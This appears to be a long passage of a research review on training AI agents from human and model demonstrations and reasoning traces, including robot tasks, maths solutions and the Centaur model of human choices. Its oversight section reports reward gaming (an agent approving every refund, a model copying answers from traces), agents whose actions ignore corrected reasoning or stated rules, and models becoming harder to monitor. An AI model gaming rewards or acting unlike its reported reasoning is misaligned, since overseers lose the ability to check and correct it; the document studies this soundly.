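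The agent completed about two fewer tasks when given a whole video than when given no help. Liu and colleagues' full system scored 4.5 points higher than the whole-video version, which they credit to splitting the videos up and choosing a segment at each step. But the full system could also draw on an average of 3.6 videos per task. With one video per task, selected segments beat the whole video by only 1.1 points, or about two tasks. Most of the advantage seems to come from choosing among several demonstrations during the task.

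Without screenshots, neither transcripts of the presenters' speech nor descriptions of their actions helped the agent. In *Watch and Learn*, screenshots without actions hadn't helped either. The presenters were explaining to an audience rather than thinking aloud, and the agent received whole transcripts instead of selected parts. The results still suggest that a person's spoken explanation may be of little use to an agent unless it comes with what the person saw and did.

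Demonstrations can do much more harm in other kinds of task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with demonstrations produced by the models themselves rather than people. For each question, the prompt included three randomly chosen successful solutions to other problems. In 8 of the 15 comparisons, the models did worse with these demonstrations than when simply told to solve the problem step by step.

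The largest loss was on a mathematics benchmark, where Ministral 3's score fell from 87.5 to 68.1 per cent. Gemma 4 gained about 10 points on the same benchmark. On AppWorld, the only benchmark that required a long series of actions, all three models improved by 1.4 to 2.0 points.

Poorly matched examples could cause such losses, but so could a long prompt, because a small model has to find the question in more text. A researcher could separate these causes by replacing the examples with neutral text of the same length. If accuracy were still lower than without examples, length alone would be enough to do harm, and even a perfect demonstration would have to make up for that loss. Until a team has made this comparison for its own model, it should test demonstrations against a prompt without any, not just against other demonstrations.

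### Demonstrations for a robot controlled by GPT-6

By late 2026, a general-purpose model could control a robot without any robot-specific training. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra operate a simulated two-armed robot. The model uses camera images to choose where each gripper should go, and ordinary software plans the movement. The benchmark, RoboDojo, has 42 tasks, such as putting tubes in a rack, and gives partial credit.

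The researchers compared three ways of reusing earlier experience. The visual demonstration consisted of 16 images from a successful attempt at the same task. The text trajectory gave the arm positions, commands and results from the same attempt, in about 16,000 characters. The self-built library contained reusable operations, such as "grasp" and "place", which another AI agent wrote starting from the demonstrations and revised over five rounds of practice.

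An expert curated the demonstrations, which came from an earlier project called RoboDawn. GPT-6 Astra controls the arm in RoboDawn, so a person probably didn't control it in these demonstrations. The experiment is therefore evidence about selected demonstrations, but not directly about human traces.

| | No reuse | Visual demonstration | Text trajectory | Self-built library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
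| Score out of 100 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| Full successes | 31.0% | 35.8% | 29.0% | 26.3% |
| Dropped objects | 26 | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| Grasps that closed on nothing | 47 | 50 | 53 | 33 |
| Collisions between the arms | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per attempt | $4.94 | $5.11 | $5.84 | $5.43 |

The scores and successes come from 111 attempts, and the errors come from the 42 of these that another model reviewed on video. Wang and colleagues conclude that no form of reuse clearly improved the overall score. Both demonstrations reduced dropped objects but not empty grasps. The library reduced empty grasps but had the lowest rate of full success.

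One task shows how an agent can learn from a demonstration and still fail. The robot has to turn over a tile and add it to a row, which it can't do with one arm. Without a demonstration, GPT-6 never passed the tile to the other arm. With either kind of demonstration, it copied the handover, even though the text trajectory showed the handover only as coordinates. But it didn't copy the grip needed for the final push, and it knocked over the row and scored zero.

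The researchers left all three forms of reuse out of their final system, partly because the demonstrations came from the tasks used to score it. That is a good reason to exclude them from a benchmark entry, but it wouldn't apply to a company, which would want demonstrations of the exact tasks its agent has to do. But even demonstrations of the right task helped only slightly on average.

Information about the current scene helped more. An old demonstration can show that a tube needs two hands, but not where the tube is now. When the researchers added estimates of how far away each surface was, empty grasps fell from 41 to 16. The score reached 50.3 after they also let the model calculate positions with code and removed a limit on its number of decisions.

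### When the demonstrator is too efficient

A demonstrator who already knows where an object is may not show an agent how to search for it. *Look Before You Move* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to find an object and carry it somewhere else. The demonstrators were programs with access to the simulator's hidden information. The agent that learned from them, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, had only camera images, its instructions and its past actions.

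An agent trained on demonstrations from a program that simply moved closer to the target completed 46.3 per cent of tasks. Completion rose to 65.5 per cent when the program also chose positions that kept the target in view, and to 69.6 per cent with added demonstrations of how to find a target again after losing sight of it. All three agents trained on 28,480 examples. A fourth, trained on 152,478 examples derived from existing robot paths, completed only 38.8 per cent, so the demonstrator's behaviour mattered more than the amount of data.

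Qiu and colleagues then added reasons to a larger set of demonstrations. They used fixed templates and the simulator's data to state whether the target was visible, where it was, and whether the robot was close enough to pick it up. Adding these reasons raised success from 65.9 to 71.8 per cent, or about ten more of the 170 test tasks. Some reasons gave the direction of a target that was out of view, which the agent could infer only from its earlier actions. Such reasons can teach an agent to invent facts, but the overall effect here was positive.

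Demonstrations from human experts may have the same weakness as those from the program that took the direct route. A clerk who remembers a regular customer's history doesn't need to open it, so a recording of that clerk won't teach an agent to look it up. Recording the clerk with unfamiliar customers may produce better training data, even though those cases take longer and include more mistakes.

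## Experiments that compare human-written with machine-written reasoning

Models wrote most of the reasons in the agent experiments. To test whether this matters, researchers need to train models on human and machine reasoning about the same problems and compare the results. They have done this mostly in mathematics and programming, where a trace is a written solution and the aim is task success. Training on machine-written reasoning has usually produced better results, sometimes even when that reasoning reached the wrong answer, and researchers still disagree about why.

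### Fifty problems solved by people and by a model

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of solutions to the same 50 contest-level problems from a mathematics forum. One set came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, which writes out a long, exploratory train of thought before it answers. The model attempted each problem 512 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution per problem. Volunteers who had competed in mathematics contests wrote the other set.

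The researchers fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each set and tested it on 256 recent contest problems. They counted a fine-tuned model as a reasoning model if it clearly beat Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model over twice its size that doesn't reason at length. After training on just 20 of QwQ's solutions, the model met this standard, getting 17.1 per cent of problems right on a single attempt, compared with 11.7 per cent for the larger model.

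The table gives results for the full sets. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The last column shows how often the most common of 64 answers was right.

| Training data | Examples | Average length | Single attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ's solutions | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Volunteers' first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Volunteers' fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
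| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model that also saw examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions by an ordinary Qwen model | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| None (the larger mathematics model) | | | 11.7% | 16.1% |

The volunteers first wrote detailed accounts of their thinking and were told not to imitate reasoning models. They then revised the solutions three times. The second version had headings such as "But wait..." where an approach failed, the third started from simple special cases, and the fourth put the steps in an order in which someone might discover them. None of these revisions helped. Editing by a model did, but the results stayed far below those from QwQ's solutions.

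Machine-written solutions didn't always work either. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote nearly 5,000 correct solutions under instructions to think aloud and doubt itself, but training on them only brought the base model level with the larger model. Even QwQ's solutions didn't turn smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, into reasoning models. The base model scored only 5.4 per cent when the researchers put 20 of QwQ's solutions in its prompt instead of training on them. The success therefore depended on which model wrote the solutions, on the size of the model that learned from them, and on training rather than prompting.

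The volunteers' solutions also weren't think-aloud reports. Du and colleagues point out that people usually solve a problem informally and write it up afterwards, often stating conclusions before the steps that led to them. The fourth version imitated the order of discovery, but the writers already knew how the solution ended. The experiment shows that 50 careful explanations by experts made poor training data. Transcripts of the same people thinking aloud might have done better or worse, but nobody has tested them in this comparison.

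### Wrong machine solutions against correct human ones

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on more tasks. They fine-tuned each model on correct human solutions, machine solutions with the right answer, or machine solutions with a wrong answer. Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model, wrote the machine solutions in the table.

| Model and task | Human solutions | Machine, right answers | Machine, wrong answers |
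|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, contest mathematics | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, contest mathematics | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contest mathematics | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B, school mathematics | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, school mathematics | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B, programming | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 40% | 49% | 43% |
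| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 28% | 47% | 45% |

Training on machine solutions with wrong answers gave better results than training on correct human solutions in seven of the nine rows. The exceptions are the two mathematics tasks for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already good at them before training. For that model, human solutions worked best on contest mathematics, even compared with solutions by a larger model from the same family.

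These are the best scores from any point in training, which inflates every column and makes small gaps unreliable. Llama's average score over training on contest mathematics was 15 per cent with the wrong solutions and 17 per cent with the human ones, so the apparent advantage of the wrong solutions there disappears. Their advantage on school mathematics is much more solid, at 49 per cent against 25.

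These models seem to have learned very little from the human solutions. After training on 7,500 of them, Gemma-2-2B and Llama scored 17 and 19 per cent on contest mathematics. Both got the same scores without this training when their prompt contained four worked examples.

A solution with a wrong answer can still be partly useful. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from six if the choice must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. There are three ways with both mathematics courses and three with each one alone, so the answer is 9. In one solution, the model split the problem into these three cases but miscounted two of them and got 15. In another, it counted the same three choices three times and got 9 by luck. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong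 answers had only minor problems, and four of those with right answers had faulty reasoning.

Correctness still mattered in Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The three models scored 34 to 38 per cent after training on correct machine solutions and 16 to 21 per cent after training on wrong ones. Countdown has no human solutions to compare with these.

### Why human solutions might teach less

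Chandra and colleagues' main explanation is that human solutions are further from what the student model would write itself. They estimate this distance from the student's logarithmic loss per token on the solutions at the start of training. For Gemma-2-2B, the loss started at 0.86 on the human solutions to contest problems and 0.57 on the correct machine ones. This means the model gave each next token a probability of roughly 42 per cent (e^−0.86) in a human solution and 57 per cent in a machine solution. On this account, much of the training on unfamiliar text goes into learning the wording, which leaves less for learning the mathematics.

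To test this, the researchers had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Gemma-2-2B's score on contest mathematics rose from 17 to 20 per cent, and a 9-billion-parameter version's rose from 30 to 37 per cent, above the 34 per cent it reached with correct machine solutions. All three models also improved at programming. This is good evidence that the way a human solution is written affects how much a model learns from it.

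The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence that distance is the cause. Paraphrasing lowered the human solutions' perplexity, another measure of how improbable the model finds a text, by only 3 per cent. If the two measures are comparable, this closed about a tenth of the gap between human and machine solutions, yet it produced half of the gain for the smaller Gemma model and more than all of it for the larger. Paraphrasing by one model also makes the solutions more alike. Du and colleagues suspect that their volunteers' varied styles were part of the problem, and Chandra and colleagues' result fits that explanation equally well. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase ends with the standard answer line requested in the prompt and the human original does not, so some of the gain could come from learning that format.

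Solutions aren't necessarily good training data just because the student model can predict them easily. Chandra and colleagues had the larger Gemma model write completely flawed solutions. One calculated the lemons needed for a small batch of lemonade by multiplying by the square root of the number in a larger batch. The smaller model assigned these solutions as high a probability as good machine-written ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. But as their share of its training data rose from none to a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all, its score fell from 23 per cent to 18, 14, 12 and 8. Du and colleagues' results support this. The ordinary Qwen model is a close relative of the student, so its solutions were presumably easy for the student to predict, but training on thousands of them helped less than training on 20 of QwQ's.

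The length of the solutions can't explain Du and colleagues' result. When they chose shorter solutions by QwQ, averaging 2,421 tokens, the student still got 19.7 per cent right on a single attempt, although these solutions were shorter than any of the volunteers' four versions. Longer QwQ solutions raised the score to at most about 23 per cent. Extra reasoning can also hurt performance. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model progressively longer portions of a reasoning model's work. On about 70 per cent of problems, the model failed with some longer portion after succeeding with a shorter one, though chance variation between attempts may account for some of this.

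Omitted steps are harder to rule out as an explanation. People who are good at mathematics skip steps they find obvious, as expert tutors leave things out when they describe how they teach. The paraphrases kept roughly the same steps and still helped, so missing steps can't be the whole explanation, but they could account for the remaining gap in the smaller Gemma model. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers explained far more than a textbook would, but a reconstruction may still leave out the many small checks and abandoned ideas that fill a reasoning model's output. Expressions such as "but wait" matter little, since the student did almost as well after the researchers deleted them from QwQ's solutions. A better test would have people restore the skipped steps in their own words, then have a model paraphrase half the results. Comparing the four combinations of steps (skipped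 or restored) and wording (human or model) would separate the effects of the two.

If a company has a clerk's reasons on file, the cheapest option is to have a model reword them and check whether the agent improves. But the model might remove useful details. A clerk might write "Under fifty pounds I don't bother with the refund history", which is unusual in an account of a refund, and a paraphrase could easily turn it into a general remark about proportionate checks. That loss would matter most if the aim is to predict what this clerk will do.

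### Human and machine reasons as examples in a prompt

Experts' reasons can also do worse than a model's when no training is involved. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025) asked Claude models to decide whether a skill is essential to a work task, such as whether mentoring requires verbal communication. Four annotators at Amazon had labelled 973 skill-task pairs. All four agreed on only 22 per cent, then discussed the rest and recorded 314 reasons for their decisions.

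The prompt contained detailed instructions and labelled examples, with reasons written by either the annotators or a model. The table gives F1 scores against the annotators' agreed labels, averaged over the two possible answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
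| 10, human reasons | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 10, model reasons | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 50, human reasons | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 50, model reasons | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The human-written reasons helped the two weaker models but considerably harmed the strongest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also performed slightly worse with ten examples containing model-written reasons than with the instructions alone. It benefited only from many more examples, reaching 0.95 with 300, or 0.97 with 200 when it reasoned at length.

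The comparison between human-written and model-written reasons was uneven. For each example, software generated six model-written reasons and kept the ones that gave the best results on validation data, whereas the annotators' reasons were used unchanged. The annotators had also written theirs while settling disagreements, so their examples came from disputed pairs, while the model could also write reasons for easy pairs. Itoku and colleagues didn't test the labelled examples without reasons, so it's unclear whether the human reasons themselves caused the harm.

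The human and model reasons also differed in content. For mentoring, the annotators wrote one sentence stating that a mentor has to share knowledge and give feedback through effective verbal communication. The model produced about thirty short lines, which included the question of whether mentoring could succeed without speech. That question is the test for "essential", and the annotators must have asked it in their discussions, but they left it out of their written reason. Someone who collects reasons from staff could ask this kind of question directly, as interviewers do in the Critical Decision Method.

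### When a complete trace gives the answer away

An expert's trace can do harm even if every step is correct and clear. Reinforcement learning can hardly get started on problems that a model almost never solves, and one remedy is to put an expert's trace in the prompt while the model practises. *Hide to Guide* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B-Base, which saw the traces only during training. All the traces came from models, mainly DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment is about expert traces in general, not specifically human ones.

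| What the model saw while practising | Mathematics | Programming | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no practice) | 38.1% | 51.3% | 20.8% |
| The problem | 47.6% | 56.5% | 45.6% |
| The problem and a complete trace | 41.0% | 55.7% | 23.2% |
| The problem and a masked trace | 50.3% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Complete traces removed most of the benefit of practice in mathematics and nearly all of it in search. The reward depended only on the final answer, which was in the prompt, so the model could earn the reward by copying, but it had nothing to copy in the test. In the search task, it relied on the results already in the trace and stopped making proper searches.

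The researchers fixed this by masking the parts of each trace that gave the answer away: all numbers in the mathematics traces, program code in the programming traces, and the names of people, places and other entities in the search traces. The model could still read how the expert had divided up the problem, but had to fill in the blanks itself. In mathematics, masking only the final answer gave 43.2 per cent, masking the answer wherever it appeared gave 48.0, and masking every number gave 50.3. Masking the same amount of text at random gave about 39 per cent, so the benefit came from which text was masked rather than how much.

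The gains over ordinary practice are modest, about three percentage points on each task. The harm from complete traces is much larger, and there is no obvious reason it should depend on who wrote them. If a trainer shows an agent the clerk's whole record of the kettle case and rewards it for approving the refund, the agent can learn to copy the decision from the last line. A masked record would keep "check the delivery date against the returns limit" and hide the dates and the decision. *LeAct* avoids the problem by training the student to write a reason and an action without seeing the expert's choice. Human records may be harder to mask than machine ones, because a clerk who writes "same as this morning's" reveals the answer without any number or name that software could find.

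### What learned reasons offer an overseer

An agent's reasons could be useful even if they didn't improve its performance, because a person could check them. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) make this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, contrasting systems built from steps that people can understand and check with systems trained end to end on final results. People can check steps even when results arrive too late to train on, as with long-range forecasts and policy decisions. Checking steps also makes it harder for a system to game the measure of success. For example, an agent rewarded for avoiding complaints might learn to approve every refund, and a supervisor who followed its steps would notice that it no longer opened the photographs. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that the history of machine learning is discouraging, since end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in both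 vision and language.

Thought Cloning used an agent's learned thoughts to stop forbidden actions before they happened. Human reasoning traces seem well suited to this kind of oversight because they show steps that people already understand. But the oversight works only if people can follow the agent's reasons and those reasons govern what it does.

The reasoning traces that are best for training a model may be harder for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time, using DeepSeek-R1's traces, GPT-4o-mini's summaries and explanations of those traces, or short correct traces generated by a program. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's traces. They also showed each kind of trace to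 25 people, who rated how well they could follow it. R1's traces scored lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5. The program's traces scored highest, at between 4.6 and 4.9, but training on them produced some of the least accurate models.

No person wrote any of these traces, and the ratings measure how clear a trace seems, not whether a reader would catch a mistake in it. A company could also train a model on the long traces and show its supervisors summaries, which people rated at about 4.5. The supervisors would then rely on the summaries to include any mistakes.

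How closely a model's actions follow its reasoning depends on which part of the reasoning is examined. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in as a share of the pot, a rule for combining the two, and a decision. The action almost always matched the stated decision, with mismatch rates of 0.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A cruder program that searched the models' free text for phrases like "should raise" gave rates of 22 to 26 per cent for Claude and Gemini, mostly because it picked up options the model had mentioned and rejected. An overseer should therefore make the agent state its decision on a separate line.

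The decision followed less reliably from the reasoning. In 11 per cent of its decisions, Claude Haiku broke the rule it had just written down. In one case it estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7 per cent. Its rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the pot odds by more than 5 percentage points, but it called, explaining that the hand was marginal. In all but one of its 218 lapses, it acted more cautiously than the rule required. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only 3 per cent of decisions, so the problem varies a lot between models.

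The rule came from the prompt and is a fairly crude way to play poker, so some of this caution may have been sensible. But an overseer who had read and approved the rule would still have predicted the agent's action incorrectly. Wang roughly halved the lapses by telling the model to apply the rule mechanically. These agents were only prompted, so an agent trained on people's reasons might behave differently.

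In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on GPT-5.4's reasoning and actions in text-based household tasks, science experiments and tool use. At several points in training, they compared the action a model chose after reasoning with the one it chose when forced to act immediately. Actions chosen after reasoning were better throughout, but immediate actions improved just as fast, so the advantage of reasoning never grew. The desktop agent OpenCUA had also lost little performance when it skipped its reasoning.

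Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different action. The longer a model had trained, the more often it still chose its original action. This could be appropriate, since the replacement didn't fit the situation, but it means that a supervisor who corrects the agent's reasoning may not change what it does. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to agents' long prompts, which already contain most of the information needed to choose an action. They didn't find the same trend in question-answering tasks with short prompts.

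They then left the action out of the training signal in 30 per cent of examples, so that the model learned only the reasoning from those examples. On unfamiliar household tasks, the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and the advantage of reasoning before acting generally grew. This would be easy to try with human traces that include reasoning, although it can't correct a clerk's rationalisation.

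The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A supervisor of a refund agent built on such a model would also need a log of the screens the agent opened, to see whether it had skipped the refund history even if it wrote nothing about it.

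## Tests of transfer to new people, tasks and settings

Most of the experiments so far tested a model on cases much like those in its training records. The usual evidence for transfer is a held-out test, in which researchers keep some data out of training and measure how well the model predicts it. The strength of that evidence depends on which data they kept out.

If researchers withhold some people and train on others doing the same task, a good score shows that the model has learned habits that people share and hasn't just memorised individuals. It doesn't show that the model could predict the same people on another task. Researchers can also withhold a cover story, for example by training on a game about spaceships and testing on the same game retold with magic carpets. Success shows that the model doesn't depend on particular words. Withholding a task structure tests whether the model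 can handle a different set of choices or rules. Withholding a whole domain, such as logic, tests whether it has learned anything about people that applies to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### How Centaur learned from people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, ran all four kinds of test on Centaur, which they made by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B. Their data came from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices, such as between gambles or between slot machines with unknown payouts. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

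Centaur learned by behavioural cloning, and the training signal came only from the words that recorded a person's response. The researchers left Llama's own weights unchanged and added small trainable parts called adapters. If *X* is the input to a layer of the network and *W* its original weights, the layer's output becomes

*Y* = *XW* + α*XL*₁*L*₂

where *L*₁ squeezes the input down to eight numbers, *L*₂ expands them again, and α sets how strongly the adapter counts. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, *W* has a million weights, while *L*₁ and *L*₂ have 16,000 between them. Over the whole model, the adapters added only 0.15 per cent to the number of parameters. Training made one pass through the data, because longer training made Centaur fit the training records too closely.

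The table gives the average logarithmic loss per response, where lower is better. The rows aren't comparable with each other, because some tasks offer more options than others.

| What was new | Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | The withheld tenth of participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
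| Task structure | Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | (none) |

A loss of 0.44 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64 per cent, and Llama's 0.58 is equivalent to 56 per cent. Centaur also beat the models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks in all but one experiment. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, whereas here each model used one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur could adjust to each new person by reading their earlier choices in the session.

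The test with three options is easier than it looks, because Centaur had trained on games with two options and on games with more than three. The specialised model came from a two-option game and did little better than random guessing, which would score about 1.10. Centaur's advantage over Llama is therefore more informative than its advantage over the specialised model.

In logic, Centaur clearly improved on Llama, but its predictions may still have been poor. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which gives five answer choices per question. If the experiment also did, a model that assigned all five the same probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

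On the wider set of new tasks in the post-training study by Binz and colleagues, Centaur's advantage over its base model averaged 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

The spaceship and carpet stories describe the same two-step game. The first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may win a treasure. The odds of winning drift over time. In *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS* by Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), general-purpose language models received information about the structure of this game but no fine-tuning on human choices. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, so success with a new cover story may not require fine-tuning on millions of human choices.

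Da Pelo and colleagues' measurements are weak evidence for this, though. They couldn't always read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. They set the models' randomness to zero, where a model should give nearly the same answer every time, so the counts may not reflect its real uncertainty. They themselves treat the comparison with Centaur as descriptive.

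Alternatively, Centaur may ignore the task and extrapolate from patterns in a person's earlier key presses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four tasks by removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur predicted people less well than with the original text but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It beat them on two tasks even when it was given only the sequence of key presses.

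Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. The false instruction is a doubtful test of this because the people in the records never received it. If someone has pressed both keys for fifty rounds, a good model should predict that they will continue, regardless of the new instruction. The result with key presses alone is more worrying.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* followed this up with 27 experiments and eight smaller models trained on Centaur's data. The researchers measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived when they removed part of the text:

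*R* = (ln *k* − loss after removal) / (ln *k* − original loss)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the loss from guessing. With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If removing the instructions raised a model's loss from 0.44 to 0.48, the model would keep 0.21/0.25, or 84 per cent, of its advantage over guessing.

That was in fact the average without instructions. When the researchers also replaced what people saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", *R* fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the key presses and a minimal instruction, it was −0.26. Choice history is therefore not enough on most tasks. The models had never trained on such vague text, which may explain some of the drop, but the results still suggest that the models mostly used what the participants had seen and been told.

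### When Centaur has to act for itself

In all the tests above, Centaur predicted a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices. A simulated participant has to continue from its own earlier choices, which can cause distribution shift.

Suppose a person picks the left of two slot machines for 50 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one for the next 50. A rule that always repeats the previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the person's last 99 choices. But if the same rule is used to make the choices, it never switches machines.

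Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a game like this. One machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. On average, Centaur switched only weakly to the better machine. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama predicted the recorded choices less well but switched more convincingly. The recorded choices came from a simple learning program, not from people, so the test doesn't measure exactly how far Centaur was from human behaviour. But people reliably switch in such games, so an agent that never does imitates them poorly.

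The second test used human data and a task from Centaur's training set. Players choose between two machines either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices, because they can use what they learn in later rounds. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't show this effect when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had instead found that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task and earned a similar average score (54.1 against 52.8). The conflict may be partly due to how the two groups summarised behaviour. Binz and colleagues compared scores and the settings of a fitted model, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine in each round. Testing this explanation would require running both analyses on the same simulated games.

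The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. A player has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept using the old rule after a change, and abandoned correct rules, much more often than the students who took the test. A specialised model predicted and imitated the students better than Centaur did.

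Part of this gap could come from the format, because the students saw pictures of cards while Centaur read descriptions such as "one blue cross". In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) similarly object that nobody has given people the text versions that Centaur reads in its own tests. Until someone does, a mismatch could be due to the translation into text, and a match shows only that Centaur can predict human behaviour from a written account of it.

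### Small changes in wording that change the meaning

The magic-carpet test reworded a problem without changing it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) instead changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios by altering a word or two in each. For example, a man who sets traps to kill stray cats now sets them to kill rats. The researchers asked 374 people to rate either the original or the changed scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both.

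Centaur's ratings correlated 0.99 with people's on the original scenarios but 0.61 on the changed ones, where Llama's correlation was about the same (0.64). People's average rating moved by 2.20 points per scenario, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. GPT-4o-mini rated a campaign to release "rightfully convicted prisoners" at 3.81, almost the same as the campaign for wrongfully convicted ones, while people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35.

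The fall in correlation exaggerates the problem a little. The original scenarios were all clearly good or clearly bad, so a model could get a high correlation by telling the two apart. Many of the changed scenarios are odd and fall in the middle, where small errors affect the correlation more. But the choice of scenarios doesn't explain why the models' answers changed too little, and Centaur's training on human choices didn't help. A refund agent could make the same mistake when a request closely resembles earlier ones except that the customer writes "I dropped it" instead of "they dropped it".

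### A reply from some of Centaur's authors

Some of the Centaur team have since worked with one of Namazova's co-authors. Their paper, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), accepts that Centaur differs from people in some respects but argues that the model can still be useful for finding theories about them.

The researchers tested this on choices between two products with several ratings of varying reliability. Language-model agents started with two well-known theories of how people choose. In each of 25 rounds, the agents designed experiments to distinguish the current theories, used Centaur to simulate the participants, and rewrote whichever theory did worse. The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory predicted the share of people choosing each product with a mean squared error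 of 0.021, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The original theories had errors of 0.110 and 0.161. Theories that the same process had developed with human participants had an error of 0.018, but they had an advantage because they were developed on those ten experiments.

The argument that a simulator needs to be right only about the differences between competing theories is reasonable, but the test did not cover Centaur's known weaknesses. Each choice was independent of the last and participants got no feedback, so Centaur never had to detect a change. The agents proposing the theories may also have had a lot of information about how people choose. A run with plain Llama as the simulated participant would show how much Centaur contributed.

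### Larger models transfer better

Centaur's size matters little for predicting new people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on Centaur's data. The table compares eight of them, from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with the study's best model without fine-tuning.

| | New people, familiar experiments | New people, 18 new experiments |
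|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight fine-tuned models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight fine-tuned models | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Qwen3-14B without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |

On familiar experiments, fine-tuning improved the smallest Qwen model's score from 0.731 to 0.528, where lower is better. Using a model over twenty times larger improved the score by only another 0.019. With a large enough adapter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur, which scored 0.524.

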